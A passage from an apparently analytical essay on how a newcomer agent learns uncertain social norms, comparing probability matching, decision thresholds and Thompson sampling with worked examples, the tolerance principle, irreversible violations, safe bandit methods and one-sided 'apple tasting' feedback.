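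Such an agent should still draw more than one set when a mistake would cause a large loss. If it draws ten sets and stays out of the orchard whenever at least one contains the ban, it stays out 97% of the time at *p* = 0.3. Its expected loss is about 1.06, compared with 2.4 for a single draw.

### Changing environments and competitors

*Probability matching and Kelly betting* (Reasonable Deviations, 2022) argues that matching can also benefit a population while harming individuals. Suppose animals nest either in a valley or on a hill. In seven years out of ten, drought kills every nest on the hill, and in the other three a flood kills every nest in the valley. Each surviving animal leaves three offspring. Each animal is most likely to survive in the valley, but if they all nest there, the first flood wipes out the species. Long-run growth is highest, at about 63% a year on average, when 70%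 nest in the valley and 30% on the hill. With 90% in the valley, it falls to about 40%.

The blog compares this to the Kelly criterion, a rule for deciding how much to bet. In both cases gains and losses multiply from one round to the next, so a single total loss is permanent. The newcomer's losses add rather than multiply. Missing an apple today doesn't reduce the value of tomorrow's apple, so the newcomer has no reason to hedge. If one violation could get it expelled for good, it should assign that violation a very large penalty, which is a reason to stay out more often than *p*.

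The need to notice change does not justify probability matching here either. A person who never predicts red can still notice if red becomes the common light, because the lights are visible whatever the person predicts. Residents are likewise visible whatever the newcomer does. A learner that expects change should give old observations less weight, which moves its probabilities closer to its initial beliefs. It can still choose the best option under those probabilities.

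Slow learning by trial and error can produce probability matching without anyone intending it. *Probability matching and reinforcement learning* shows that agents that repeat rewarded actions can end up choosing each action in proportion to its probability of being best, and offers this as an evolutionary explanation of why people match. This may explain where matching comes from, but it doesn't make matching a good choice for an agent that can calculate.

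Competition changes the calculation more. Suppose ten birds share two feeders, one of which supplies 70% of the food. If all ten use the richer feeder, each gets 7% of the food, and a bird that moved to the other feeder would get 30%. If seven use the richer feeder and three use the other, the group as a whole is matching, each bird gets 10%, and none gains by moving. This argument for matching doesn't carry over to norms, because it depends on each bird getting less as more birds use the same feeder, and a ban on entering the orchard doesn't become less real when many people obey it.

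The newcomer's neighbours in the settlement want to know what it will do, so random choices are a nuisance to them. Unpredictability helps against an opponent, such as a goalkeeper trying to guess where a penalty kick will go, but the newcomer has no such opponent.

### How people settle on a convention

None of these experiments involved learning a social rule. In *A Simple Threshold Captures the Social Learning of Conventions*, Guilbeault, Caplan and Yang (2026) studied how people learn one and found signs of both matching and a threshold. Their participants chose probabilistically at first, then settled on one option once it had become common enough in their experience.

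Most of the data came from earlier experiments with a naming game. In the version described in *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions* (2015), people recruited online took positions in a network and met one neighbour at a time. Both saw the same picture, such as a face, and each typed a name for it without being able to talk. Each earned 50 cents if the names matched and lost 25 if they didn't. They then met other neighbours and named the same picture again. The groups that Guilbeault and colleagues analysed had 24, 48 or 96 members and usually agreed on a name within 20 to 30 rounds.

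The researchers reconstructed what each player had seen before each choice and compared four models of what the player would do next. *How People Learn Social Norms*, a summary of the study, describes the models and gives success rates for rounds in which a player's memory was already full:

| Model | What the player does | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Repeats the most recent successful name | 81.1% |
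| Optimisation | Uses the most common name in memory | 75.2% |
| Frequency matching | Uses each name as often as it occurs in memory | Below 87.9% |
| Threshold | Uses a name consistently once it fills at least 8 of 12 memory slots, and explores until then | 87.9% |

According to Penn Today, players using the threshold model explore by choosing names at random, weighted by how often each has come up. This is frequency matching, after which players commit to a name. Penn Today gives the optimiser a success rate of roughly six in ten, lower than the threshold model's.

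The optimiser did especially badly before a convention had formed, predicting only about 31% of choices. When the leading name made up 48% of a player's memory, the player chose it about 61% of the time, more often than a frequency matcher would (48%) but less often than an optimiser would (100%).

The size of the threshold model's lead over the optimiser is puzzling. If both models remember the same rounds, they make the same prediction whenever one name fills eight memory slots, so the lead must come from the other rounds. In those rounds, the threshold model guesses at random among the remembered names, so it should be right less often than the optimiser, which always guesses the most common one. Matching is less accurate than maximising for the same reason. The lead may partly reflect how the researchers scored probabilistic predictions, or differences in what each model remembered.

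This problem affects the other tests less. Guilbeault and colleagues also compared the threshold with several kinds of optimisation, including Bayesian inference, and the threshold still described the players' behaviour better.

They then ran an experiment whose design and analysis they had preregistered. *The Mysterious Process of Human Learning That Machines Can't Copy* (Levitt, 2026) describes it as a "Mind Reading Game" in which each participant had to predict whether someone else would choose red or blue. *Psychology suggests that people do not adopt an office habit* (OKDiario, 2026) reports that 782 of the 800 people recruited completed the game and passed an attention check. The threshold model reproduced participants' rates of learning better than any rival model. This is stronger evidence than the naming game because the researchers controlled what each participant saw, including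 the amount of misleading noise, and nobody was forming a convention with a whole group at the same time.

A final comparison used a 2018 experiment, described in *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024), in which experimenters planted players who always pushed a new name. These players made up between 15% and 35% of each group, and the new name reached 72% uptake in groups where they made up at least 25%. The imitation model predicted that even 10% would be enough to overturn the old name, which did not happen.

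The proportion of planted players may matter so much because each player remembers 12 encounters and stops treating the old name as settled when at least five of them are exceptions. If everyone else still uses the old name and 15% of encounters are with planted players, about 2% of players reach that threshold at any time. At 25%, about 16% do, and once those players start trying other names, they become exceptions for everybody else.

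### The tolerance principle

The cut-off of 8 out of 12 comes from linguistics. Yang, in *A User's Guide to the Tolerance Principle*, proposes that a learner adopts a rule covering *N* items only if the number of exceptions, *e*, satisfies

$$e \le \frac{N}{\ln N}$$

For 12 items, 12/ln 12 is about 4.8, so the learner can tolerate four exceptions and needs eight examples that fit. The limit is 21 exceptions for 100 items and 144 for 1,000, so the required share of examples that fit rises from 67% to 79% and then to almost 86%.

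Yang derives the formula from how long it takes to find the right form of a word. Suppose a speaker checks all the known exceptions, most common first, before applying the general rule to a regular word. Without a rule, the speaker would have to search a complete list of words. With 100 words, searching the list takes about 19 steps on average, using a rule with 10 exceptions takes about 9, and using a rule with 30 exceptions takes about 23. A child should therefore adopt the rule if there are 10 exceptions and memorise the words if there are 30.

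*The threshold of rule productivity in infants* explains that, under the Tolerance Principle, a learner applies a rule fully if the number of exceptions is below a limit and has no rule if it is above. Friedman, Harnad and Shi (2026), in *Tolerance Principle and Small Language Model Learning*, report that Yang considers the principle applicable to any learning that requires generalising a rule that may have exceptions.

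In one experiment, children learned nine invented nouns. Almost all of them used a plural ending for new nouns when five of the nine shared it and the other four were irregular, but none did when only three shared it. In another experiment, 14-month-old infants generalised a word order that 11 of 16 examples followed, but not one that 10 of 16 followed, which matches the formula's limit of five exceptions out of 16.

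Yang admits that the principle works better than its derivation can explain. The derivation assumes that a few words are very common and most are rare, but the infants heard every item equally often. The derivation also replaces an exact sum with a logarithm that is accurate only when *N* is large. For nine nouns, the exact sum allows three exceptions, but the children tolerated four, as the logarithmic approximation predicts.

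Other learners, in an experiment reported in *Linguistic Rule Generalisation Creates the Same Distributional Structure That Feeds It*, did not behave as the formula predicts. Some learned eight words, half with one ending and half with another. The formula allows three exceptions for eight words, so neither ending should have become a rule. Others learned 12 words, eight of which shared an ending, so that ending should have become a rule.

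Applying the principle to conventions also changes what the learner counts. In language, Yang counts different words, so hearing "walked" a hundred times counts once. The players in the naming game kept naming the same picture, so the model counts encounters instead. The original argument for the formula is about searching a list of words, and it doesn't explain why someone should need eight matching encounters out of 12. The formula may still describe what people do, but only as an empirical regularity.

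### Consistency and probability

A learner using the tolerance principle looks at how consistently others behave, while Oldenburg and Tan's threshold θ applies to the probability that a norm holds. The two criteria can lead to opposite decisions about the same norm.

Suppose residents would avoid the orchard 70% of the time if there were a loosely kept ban, and 50% of the time if there were none. The newcomer initially assigns the ban a 5% probability, then sees people stay out on 8 of 12 occasions. Four exceptions are few enough that it should adopt the ban under the tolerance principle, but the ban's probability under Bayes' rule has risen only to about 9%, far below 95%.

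After 120 occasions, people have stayed out 80 times, the same share as before. The tolerance principle now allows only 25 exceptions and there have been 40, so under that principle the newcomer should drop the ban. But the probability has risen to about 97%, so a newcomer with θ = 0.95 should start obeying. A pattern can be too irregular to be a useful rule of grammar and still be very strong evidence that something is influencing people's behaviour.

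The conflict would arise less often in the naming game, where the model stores only 12 encounters. Yang also doubts that language learners ever keep track of more than a few hundred items.

The finding that people commit at a threshold therefore does not support a θ of 0.95. Their exploration before committing was also not Thompson sampling over norms, because the players drew from the names they remembered and did not need to estimate whether a rule existed.

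### What a naming game leaves out

In a naming game, all names are equally good as long as both players choose the same one, so nobody gives up anything by conforming. Every mismatch loses the same 25 cents, so the best choice is the name most likely to match. Suppose the next partner will use one name with probability 0.48 and each of two others with probability 0.26. A player who always chooses the leading name earns 11 cents a round on average, while a player who chooses each name with the same probability as the partner earns about 2 cents.

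The orchard's ban forbids something the newcomer wants, and the harm from breaking it may far outweigh the benefit of an apple. Players who commit after eight matches out of 12 could be much too slow if a violation led to a beating, or much too quick if conforming meant going hungry. The tolerance principle has no term for either harm.

The players also create the convention they are learning. If enough of them settle on "Emma", it becomes the right name, so a player who commits early helps make that choice correct. But a newcomer can't end an existing ban by deciding that it doesn't exist.

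Guilbeault and colleagues leave the effects of identity, status and power to future work, according to Neuroscience News' *Mathematical Rule for How Social Norms Click*. These effects matter for many of the candidate norms in Oldenburg and Tan's game, where a farmer and a cleaner have different duties. If three farmers pay the cleaner and nine non-farmers don't, a learner that counts everyone finds nine exceptions to a payment rule, while one that counts only farmers finds none.

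## Variance and the cost of a violation

Oldenburg and Tan describe thresholding as low in variance and suggest it for norms that are costly to break. This is easiest to check with beliefs that stay fixed, so that neither rule gains anything from learning. A newcomer that complies loses *b*, and one that doesn't comply loses *pC* on average. Under sampling it complies with probability *p*, so its expected loss is

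$$pb + (1-p)pC$$

With the orchard's values (*b* = 1, *C* = 10) and a ban that is 60% likely, the expected loss is 1 for staying out, 6 for going in and 3 for Thompson sampling. A newcomer with a threshold of 0.95 goes in, while one with a threshold of 0.1 stays out. The table gives the expected loss per decision for other beliefs.

| Probability of the ban | θ = 0.95 | θ = 0.1 | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
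| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.53 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 1 | 2.4 |
| 0.6 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 0.96 | 1 | 1 | 1.34 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 1 | 1.09 |

When the probability of the ban is between 0.1 and 0.95, sampling loses less than the high threshold. Above 0.95 it loses more, because the newcomer still sometimes enters when nearly sure of the ban, so the advice to use a threshold for costly violations is right in this range. If a violation costs 100 and the ban is 96% likely, a newcomer using a threshold of 0.95 loses 1 per decision, while one using sampling loses 4.8. But the same penalty makes the high threshold much worse in the middle of the range. When the ban is 60% likely, the threshold loses 60 per decision and sampling loses 24.6.

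A newcomer must pass through that middle range as it learns. With the numbers used at the start, its belief in the ban climbs from 5% to 96% over ten observed avoidances. Suppose it makes one decision after each observation, with a fresh draw each time if it samples. Its own estimates of its expected loss then add up to about 48 for a threshold of 0.95, 20 for sampling and 10 for a threshold of 0.1.

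### Steady behaviour and steady losses

"Variance" can refer to the agent's behaviour or to its losses. Under thresholding, the agent's behaviour doesn't vary as long as its beliefs stay the same. Its losses can still vary a great deal, because a newcomer that always goes in will violate the norm either every time or never, depending on whether the norm holds.

Suppose the newcomer faces 100 such decisions, and the ban is 60% likely throughout:

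| Rule | Loss if the ban is real | Loss if it is not | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0.95 | 1,000 | 0 | 600 | 490 |
| Sampling, one draw for all 100 decisions | 100 or 1,000 | 100 or 0 | 300 | 395 |
| Sampling, a fresh draw for each decision | about 460 | about 60 | 300 | 200 |
| θ = 0.1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The newcomer's losses vary the most with the high threshold, even though its behaviour is perfectly predictable. Its behaviour varies the most with fresh draws, but it goes in only about 40 times, so whether the ban holds makes less difference to its total losses. The standard deviation also depends on how often the newcomer resamples, and would be about 224 if it drew every ten decisions.

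Only the low threshold is steady in both senses, because with it the newcomer always complies. A dislike of uncertain losses is therefore a reason to comply more readily. If the ban is only 5% likely, going in 100 times loses 50 on average, half as much as staying out, but it carries a 5% chance of losing 1,000. A newcomer that treats a loss of 1,000 as if it were 2,000 should halve its threshold from 0.1 to 0.05. Low variance therefore favors thresholding only when the threshold is at or below *b*/*C*, which in the orchard is far below 0.95.

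### Small risks across many norms

Suppose there are 20 independent candidate bans, each 5% likely and each protecting a different apple. With either threshold, a newcomer ignores all of them. As with the 20 prohibitions on the lone apple, the chance that at least one holds is about 64%, so the newcomer will probably break a real norm. With sampling, the chance of breaking at least one real ban in the first round is still 62%, because each draw leaves out most of the bans.

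Ignoring the bans may still be the right choice, because the agent gets an apple each time it risks a violation. Ignoring them loses 10 on average, whereas obeying them all would lose 20.

The total matters more when penalties escalate. The chance that three or more of the 20 bans hold is about 7.5%. If the settlement expelled anyone who broke three norms, and the newcomer's loss from expulsion were 1,000, that risk would add about 75 to its expected loss. An agent that compares each norm with a threshold separately would miss this risk, because it comes from several bans together.

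An agent could instead limit its total risk. To keep the chance of breaking any of 20 independent norms below 5%, it would have to obey every norm that has more than about a 0.26% chance of holding. In the settlement, that means obeying all 20 from the start.

Repeating one risky action is different from taking many independent risks. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, calculate that if each of an agent's actions has a 10% chance of causing harm, the agent has a 93% chance of causing harm within 25 actions. But if there is a 10% chance that a single ban on entering the orchard holds, a newcomer that enters 25 times still has only a 10% chance of having broken the ban, although if the ban does hold, the newcomer has broken it 25 times.

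### Violations with no way back

Now suppose the settlement expels people for their first violation. If the ban is real and the newcomer thinks it is 60% likely, a threshold of 0.95 leads to expulsion on the first day. Under sampling, the newcomer has a 40% chance of violating the ban at each draw, so its chance of lasting ten draws is less than 1%. Sampling reduces the number of violations, but that helps little when a single violation leads to expulsion.

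Learning doesn't necessarily prevent expulsion. Suppose the newcomer's doubt about a real ban halves after every draw, from 40% to 20% to 10% and so on. It would commit only 0.8 violations on average over an unlimited stay, which is excellent when measured by regret. But if a single violation led to permanent expulsion, the newcomer would have a 61% chance of eventually being expelled.

Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, show how much the guarantees for sampling depend on being able to recover from mistakes. Their agent has a countable list of possible environments, which need not reset or return to earlier states. It keeps each sampled environment long enough to cover nearly all the discounted reward that remained at the time of the draw. They prove that the expected gap between the agent's prospects and the best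 achievable prospects shrinks to zero.

The theorem is less reassuring than it sounds because it measures the gap from whatever situation the agent has ended up in. An expelled newcomer with nothing left to gain has a gap of zero, since every action open to it is equally bad.

Regret does count the expulsion, because it compares the agent with one that acted well from the beginning. To show that average regret per step goes to zero, Leike and colleagues therefore have to assume *recoverability*. This condition compares an agent that follows the worst possible plan before switching to the best one with an agent that follows the best plan throughout. The difference between their prospects at the time of the switch must go to zero as the switch gets later. Without this assumption, an early mistake can reduce reward at every later step, and regret can grow in proportion to time. The theorem also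 requires some conditions on discounting, and it gives no rate at which the average falls.

Leike and colleagues warn that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap in case it contains treasure. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves a theorem reflecting a similar concern for a stronger kind of optimality, which Thompson sampling lacks. Unless near-maximal reward is guaranteed forever, an agent with this stronger optimality eventually makes every conceivable event, including its own destruction, either happen or become impossible.

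Sampling can also miss a safe option that is nearly as good as the best one. In another example from Leike and colleagues, one lever always pays slightly less than 1. Exactly one of *n* other levers pays 1, and the rest pay nothing. An agent that discounts the future enough should pull the safe lever. A sampling agent always acts as if it knows which of the other levers pays 1, so it tries about half of them before it finds the right one. With 100 other levers and a safe payment of 0.99, an agent that always pulls the safe lever earns 1 less than the maximum over 100 pulls, while the sampling agent earns about 50 less. If pulling a wrong lever meant expulsion, the sampling agent would have a 99% chance of being expelled on its first pull.

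No rule can solve this problem from trial and error alone. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, describe an agent with two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent can't tell them apart or go back after choosing. They list three ways researchers have avoided the problem: assume that agents can recover from errors, give them enough prior knowledge, or let them ask for help.

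Plaut and colleagues' agent can ask a mentor for help in unfamiliar situations, and it applies the answer to similar ones. They prove that, under standard assumptions, its average shortfall against the mentor and the rate at which it asks both go to zero. An earlier paper, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), shows why the assumptions matter. In the general case, any algorithm either asks constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. The newcomer at the orchard can ask a resident or watch what other people do, so it is better placed than an agent that can learn only by acting.

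### Safer forms of sampling

Researchers have modified Thompson sampling so that an agent can respect limits while it learns. Gangrade and Saligrama (2025), in *Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling*, study an agent that knows neither the rewards of its actions nor the constraints on them, but gets noisy information about both after each action. In each round, their safest version works as follows:

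1. Estimate the rewards and constraints from past results.
2. Add random noise to both estimates. This plays the role of drawing from a posterior.
3. Find the best action that satisfies the altered constraints.
4. Mix this action with one already known to be safe, using as much of the safe action as the uncertainty requires.

With high probability the agent never violates a constraint. Its regret over *T* rounds grows roughly with √*T*, multiplied by the factor

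$$1 + \frac{\text{reward given up by the safe action}}{\text{safety margin of the safe action}}$$

Gangrade and Saligrama interpret this factor as a measure of what the agent gives up by always being safe. If the safe action earns 0.5 less than the best one, the factor is 6 when the safe action stays 0.1 inside the limit and 51 when it stays 0.01 inside. When the agent knows of no safe action, other versions of the method let it violate constraints, but the total violation grows only about as fast as √*T*. Extra caution in other rounds doesn't offset a violation.

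They also found that adding separate noise to every constraint gives each one a separate chance of ruling out a good action. In simple experiments, the agent made useful choices less often as the number of constraints grew. Their solution uses the same random noise for rewards and constraints, so a draw that raises the reward estimates also loosens the constraints. Norm sampling with a mean-field posterior has a similar problem, because each of the 68 candidate norms is sampled independently and could forbid something harmless.

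The method doesn't transfer directly to norms, because a newcomer must either enter an orchard or stay out. Tossing a coin to decide would be safe only on average. The method also needs feedback after each action, which the newcomer may not get.

Conservative methods judge actions against a familiar way of behaving. In the version defined in *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026), each action must earn at least a fixed fraction of what a known baseline would earn in that round. *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2025) notes that ordinary Thompson sampling can't guarantee this, because the requirement rules out free exploration. A looser version applies the fraction to total earnings so far, so good rounds can make up for bad ones. That may be acceptable when a violation leads to a small fine, but not when it leads to expulsion.

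*Conservative Dueling Bandits* (2026) tests the looser version with algorithms that learn from comparisons between options and don't use Thompson sampling. Each setting had 50 simulated problems of 10,000 rounds each, and the conservative algorithms never broke the limit. Of the two ordinary algorithms, one broke it in every setting and the other in all but the loosest. Caution reduced performance most when the limit was tight. When it was loose, one conservative algorithm did at least as well as its ordinary counterpart.

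In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), the agent follows its newly learned plan only while a pessimistic estimate of the total harm stays within a limit. Otherwise, it falls back on a cautious plan.

An agent can also draw many hypotheses and look for a plan acceptable under all of them. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) does this for robots whose physical responses aren't known exactly. The robot draws a collection of models, trims the collection as data comes in, and chooses the most rewarding plan whose expected harm is within the limit in every remaining model. If it starts with a plan known to be safe and draws enough models, the expected harm stays within the limit in every episode with high probability. In two simulated balancing tasks, the method stayed within the limit throughout, while a version that checked only the average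 model did not. The method also kept a real remote-controlled race car safe while it learned to drive around an obstacle.

For norms, this means obeying every norm that appears in any draw. If each of the 68 candidates has a probability of 0.05, a newcomer obeys on average about three norms with one draw, 27 with ten draws, and 63 with 50.

### The worst hypothesis that is still plausible

Bengio and colleagues propose a cautious, deterministic rule. They compare an agent's hypotheses to a committee in which one unknown member has the right theory. If the agent averaged the members' estimates of harm, the others could outweigh the one who is right. Using the most pessimistic estimate would be safe, but an absurd theory could then block every action. So the agent considers only theories that are plausible given the evidence, and rejects an action if its chance of harm is too high under any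 of them.

A number α between 0 and 1 determines what counts as plausible. The agent ranks its hypotheses from most to least probable and keeps each one whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it. With a smaller α, the agent keeps more hypotheses and is therefore more cautious.

With one candidate norm, this rule works as a threshold. The newcomer keeps the hypothesis that the orchard is off limits if its probability is at least α, or if it is the more probable of the two hypotheses, because the rule always keeps the most probable one. A newcomer who keeps this hypothesis stays out, because going in would be certain to be a violation under it. The threshold is therefore α or 0.5, whichever is lower.

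With many norms, the rule can forbid far more than any single hypothesis does. With the 68 independent candidates at 5% each and α at 0.01, the plausible norm sets are the empty set and the 68 sets that contain a single norm. Four of those sets each ban movement in a different direction, so the rule forbids all four directions and the agent stands still, even though every plausible set allows movement in at least three.

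Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true hypothesis, that hypothesis stays plausible forever with probability at least 1 − δ. While it does, the worst plausible estimate of harm is never too low. But this can require a tiny α. If five of the 68 norms hold, the prior probability of exactly that set is about 1 in 80 million, so a 95% guarantee would require α to be below about 6 in 10 billion. The newcomer would then start with an enormous number of plausible norm sets and need a lot of evidence before it could do anything.

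In the experiment, an agent repeatedly chose among ten actions with uncertain rewards, for at most 25 steps. If a reward was too high, the agent "exploded" and the episode ended, so the most profitable actions were also the most dangerous. With a small α, the agent rejected almost every action, so it rarely died but earned little reward. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and died often. At values in between, the rule performed much like one that used the average probability of harm, though it sometimes led to both more deaths and less reward.

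Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor could show the agent which actions are harmless. For a newcomer to the settlement, excessive caution means obeying norms that don't exist. If each of the 68 candidate norms is 5% likely to hold, and obeying each one costs 1 per occasion, obeying them all costs 68. Ignoring them all costs 34 on average when each violation costs 10, and 340 when each costs 100. Obeying them all has the lower average cost only if a violation costs more than 20 times as much as compliance, which is when *b*/*C* falls below 5%.

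Even a completely cautious agent can violate an obligation. A cleaner that never moves breaks no prohibition, but it violates its obligation to clean when the river gets dirty. Methods that fall back on a safe action have the same problem, because standing still may be as much a violation as taking the wrong step.

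## Whether sampling teaches the agent which norms hold

On any one occasion, an agent loses at least as much on average by sampling as by making the choice with the lower expected loss. Sampling can make up for this only through what the agent learns. It does so in Thompson's medical problem, because a doctor finds out how well treatment B works only by giving it to somebody. But sampling teaches the agent nothing extra if it would have seen the same things anyway. The value of sampling for a newcomer to the settlement therefore depends on whether the newcomer learns about norms by watching other people, by being punished or by asking.

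### Watching other people

In Oldenburg and Tan's game, every agent sees everything the others do, wherever it is. When the newcomer updates its probability for a norm, it considers only how likely the others' actions would be if the norm held, so its own actions don't appear in the formula. If five people avoid the orchard one morning, a newcomer that spent the morning inside eating apples ends up with the same belief as one that stayed out.

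The newcomer then gains nothing by exploring and should make the choice with the lower expected loss each time. In the earlier example, where ten avoidances in a row raised the newcomer's belief in the ban from 5% to 96%, a newcomer that sampled lost about 20 and one that used a threshold of 0.1 lost about 10. Both finished with the same belief, so the extra loss from sampling produced no extra information.

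In Oldenburg and Tan's observation experiment, the learner used a threshold and still found most of the real norms within 300 steps, without deliberately experimenting. This weakens their claim that sampling promotes exploration, at least in the setting where they make it.

The newcomer's actions can matter indirectly, by changing the situations in which it sees others act. Suppose the newcomer is the cleaner and keeps the river so clean that it never sees what others do when the water is more than 55% dirty. It may come to believe that nobody may move at such times, as the learner in the experiment did. If it then draws a norm set without the obligation to clean, the river gets dirty, the others keep moving about, and the false norm loses its support. A newcomer with limited sight can also learn by walking up to the orchard fence, but it can do that without going in. (Other learners may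 treat the newcomer's behaviour as evidence too, which matters once a whole group samples.)

### When only violations get a reaction

Oldenburg and Tan leave sanctions (acts of punishment or approval) out of their experiments, partly because designers can often build the motivation to comply into machines. They point out that a sanction is evidence that a norm exists and also gives agents a reason to obey it.

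Suppose residents punish people who break the ban, and the newcomer has nobody to watch. It then learns something about whether there is a ban only if it goes in and sees whether anyone punishes it, because nobody reacts if it stays out.

Computer scientists call this kind of one-sided feedback *apple tasting*. Grant and Leslie (2021), in *Apple Tasting Revisited*, describe the example behind the name, in which a worker at a packaging plant judges from an apple's appearance whether it is bad. Tasting the apple settles the question but makes a good apple unsellable. An untasted apple goes to market, and the worker never finds out whether it was bad. Similarly, a company that monitors credit cards learns whether a payment was fraudulent only if it investigates.

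*Apple Tasting* (2023) sets out the formal version, in which the learner predicts 0 or 1 for each new case and sees the correct answer only after predicting 1. Learning a norm from punishments fits this setup because a norm sorts behaviour into two classes. For the newcomer, predicting 1 means judging that an action is allowed and taking it. The details of the situation, such as whose orchard it is and how many apples are left, correspond to the appearance of the apple.

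The argument for sampling works here. Grant and Leslie study cases described by *d* numerical features, and prove that the expected regret of Thompson sampling over *T* rounds is

$$O\!\left(\sqrt{dT\log T}\right)$$

so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. Leaving aside the logarithm, no method can make regret grow more slowly with *T* in general. The result assumes that the learner draws from its exact posterior. They cite a proof that even a small constant error in the posterior can make regret grow in proportion to *T* in some simple problems, which is a warning for norm learners that use the mean-field approximation.

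Researchers classify problems with incomplete feedback, such as apple tasting, by how fast the unavoidable regret grows. Apple tasting is "easy", with regret that grows as √*T*. In "hopeless" problems, regret grows in proportion to *T*. The newcomer would face a hopeless problem if nobody ever punished violations and it had nobody to watch or ask, because it would have no way to learn whether the ban was real.

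An agent can explore without acting at random. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (2024) proves that any class of rules learnable with full feedback in the easiest setting can also be learned from one-sided feedback without randomness. According to *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026), the 2024 paper also shows that randomised learners can make somewhat fewer mistakes, by a factor of about √(log *T*). One-sided feedback is therefore a reason to test norms, but only a weak reason to choose at random when to test them.

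### What a test violation is worth

Suppose the newcomer will stay for *T* periods and residents punish every violation. A single visit to the orchard then settles whether the ban exists. If it does, the newcomer loses *C* once and obeys for the remaining *T* − 1 periods. If it doesn't, the newcomer loses nothing. Obeying from the start loses *b* in every period. The test is therefore better when

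$$p\,[\,C + (T-1)\,b\,] < Tb, \quad \text{or} \quad T > \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{C-b}{b}$$

With *p* = 0.3 and an apple worth 1, the test does better than permanent compliance over 4 or more periods if the penalty for a violation is 10, and over 43 or more if the penalty is 100.

The same inequality gives a threshold that depends on the length of the stay. The newcomer should obey without testing only if

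$$p \ge \frac{Tb}{C + (T-1)\,b}$$

For a single period the threshold is *b*/*C*, or 0.1 in the orchard. It rises to 0.53 for ten periods and 0.92 for a hundred. The 0.95 that Oldenburg and Tan use is far too high for a single decision about the orchard, but it would be right for a newcomer planning to stay 171 periods. A long stay can't justify 0.95 in their own game, where nobody punishes anyone.

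A test is less informative if residents sometimes let violations pass. Suppose they punish half of them. If the newcomer goes in three times and nobody reacts, its probability for the ban becomes

$$p = \frac{0.3 \times 0.5^3}{0.3 \times 0.5^3 + 0.7} \approx 0.05$$

after passing through 0.18 and 0.10. If residents punish only one violation in ten, three quiet visits lower it only to 0.24.

Uncertain punishment also increases the expected loss from testing. A newcomer that keeps going in until someone punishes it will commit about two violations on average if the ban is real. If each violation reduces its payoff by 10, whether or not anybody reacts, testing starts to beat permanent compliance at 8 periods instead of 4.

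### Getting stuck in obedience

At *p* = 0.3, a newcomer with a threshold of 0.1 stays out of the orchard. If punishment is its only source of evidence, it learns nothing by staying out, so it never enters. There is a 70% chance that it is giving up an apple every day for a norm that doesn't exist.

With a threshold of 0.95, the newcomer goes in on the first day and learns whether the norm holds, although nobody chose the threshold to make it explore. A newcomer that samples goes in on the first day with probability 0.7, and if it doesn't, it will probably go in soon afterwards. The table gives the expected total loss when each violation brings a loss of 10, residents punish every violation, and the sampling newcomer draws a new sample each day.

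| Length of stay | θ = 0.1 | θ = 0.95 | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1 | 3 | 2.4 |
| 3 days | 3 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| 10 days | 10 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| 100 days | 100 | 32.7 | 33.0 |

Sampling falls between the thresholds in how readily it tests the ban, but its losses don't always fall between theirs. On a three-day stay it loses the most, because it sometimes doesn't test the ban until the last day, when the result is no longer useful.

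None of the three rules depends on the length of the stay, and neither sampling nor a fixed threshold depends on how serious a violation is. If a newcomer stays ten days and loses 100 for each violation, it loses 10 by obeying throughout, but about 33 on average with sampling or the high threshold.

Even with the high threshold, the newcomer can keep obeying a norm that doesn't hold. If it is 96% sure of the ban when it arrives, it obeys at θ = 0.95 and never learns more. With sampling, it still has a 98% chance of going in at least once in 100 days. That protects it against a lasting mistake, but isn't worthwhile with a penalty of 10, because the newcomer loses about 5 more on average than if it had obeyed.

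The time between draws matters here too. If the newcomer draws only every ten days, it commits ten violations but learns no more than it did from the first punishment, and its expected loss over 100 days at *p* = 0.3 rises from 33 to 60.

Other methods account directly for the value of information. Information-directed sampling also chooses at random, but it sets the probabilities by comparing an action's expected regret with how much the agent expects to learn from it. Grant and Leslie warn that this can lead to odd choices when some cases are much more informative than others, and they use an adjustable version to avoid the problem. In their simulations, that version and an approximate form of Thompson sampling both did better than existing methods.

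### Working out which norm the agent broke

A punishment often doesn't reveal which norm the agent broke. Taking the lone apple on someone else's land breaks about 20 of the candidate prohibitions, each of which starts with a probability of 5%. If residents reliably punish violations and nobody reacts, the agent can rule out all 20. If someone punishes the agent, it learns only that at least one of the 20 holds, and the probability of each rises to about 8%.

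An agent that uses the mean-field approximation updates its belief in each norm separately, so it treats a single punishment as proof that all 20 norms hold. It then obeys all 20, and if it never breaks any of them again, it never discovers the error.

The newcomer can learn more by choosing its tests. It could test the ban on entering other people's property separately by walking across the same land where there are no apples. Devale and colleagues study learners that may choose which case to face next. They consider this closer to real apple buying, where nobody has to take a particular apple. When the learner's class of rules contains one that fits every case, the number of mistakes over *n* cases can stay constant, grow no faster than log *n*, grow roughly as √*n* or grow in proportion to *n*, depending on the class.

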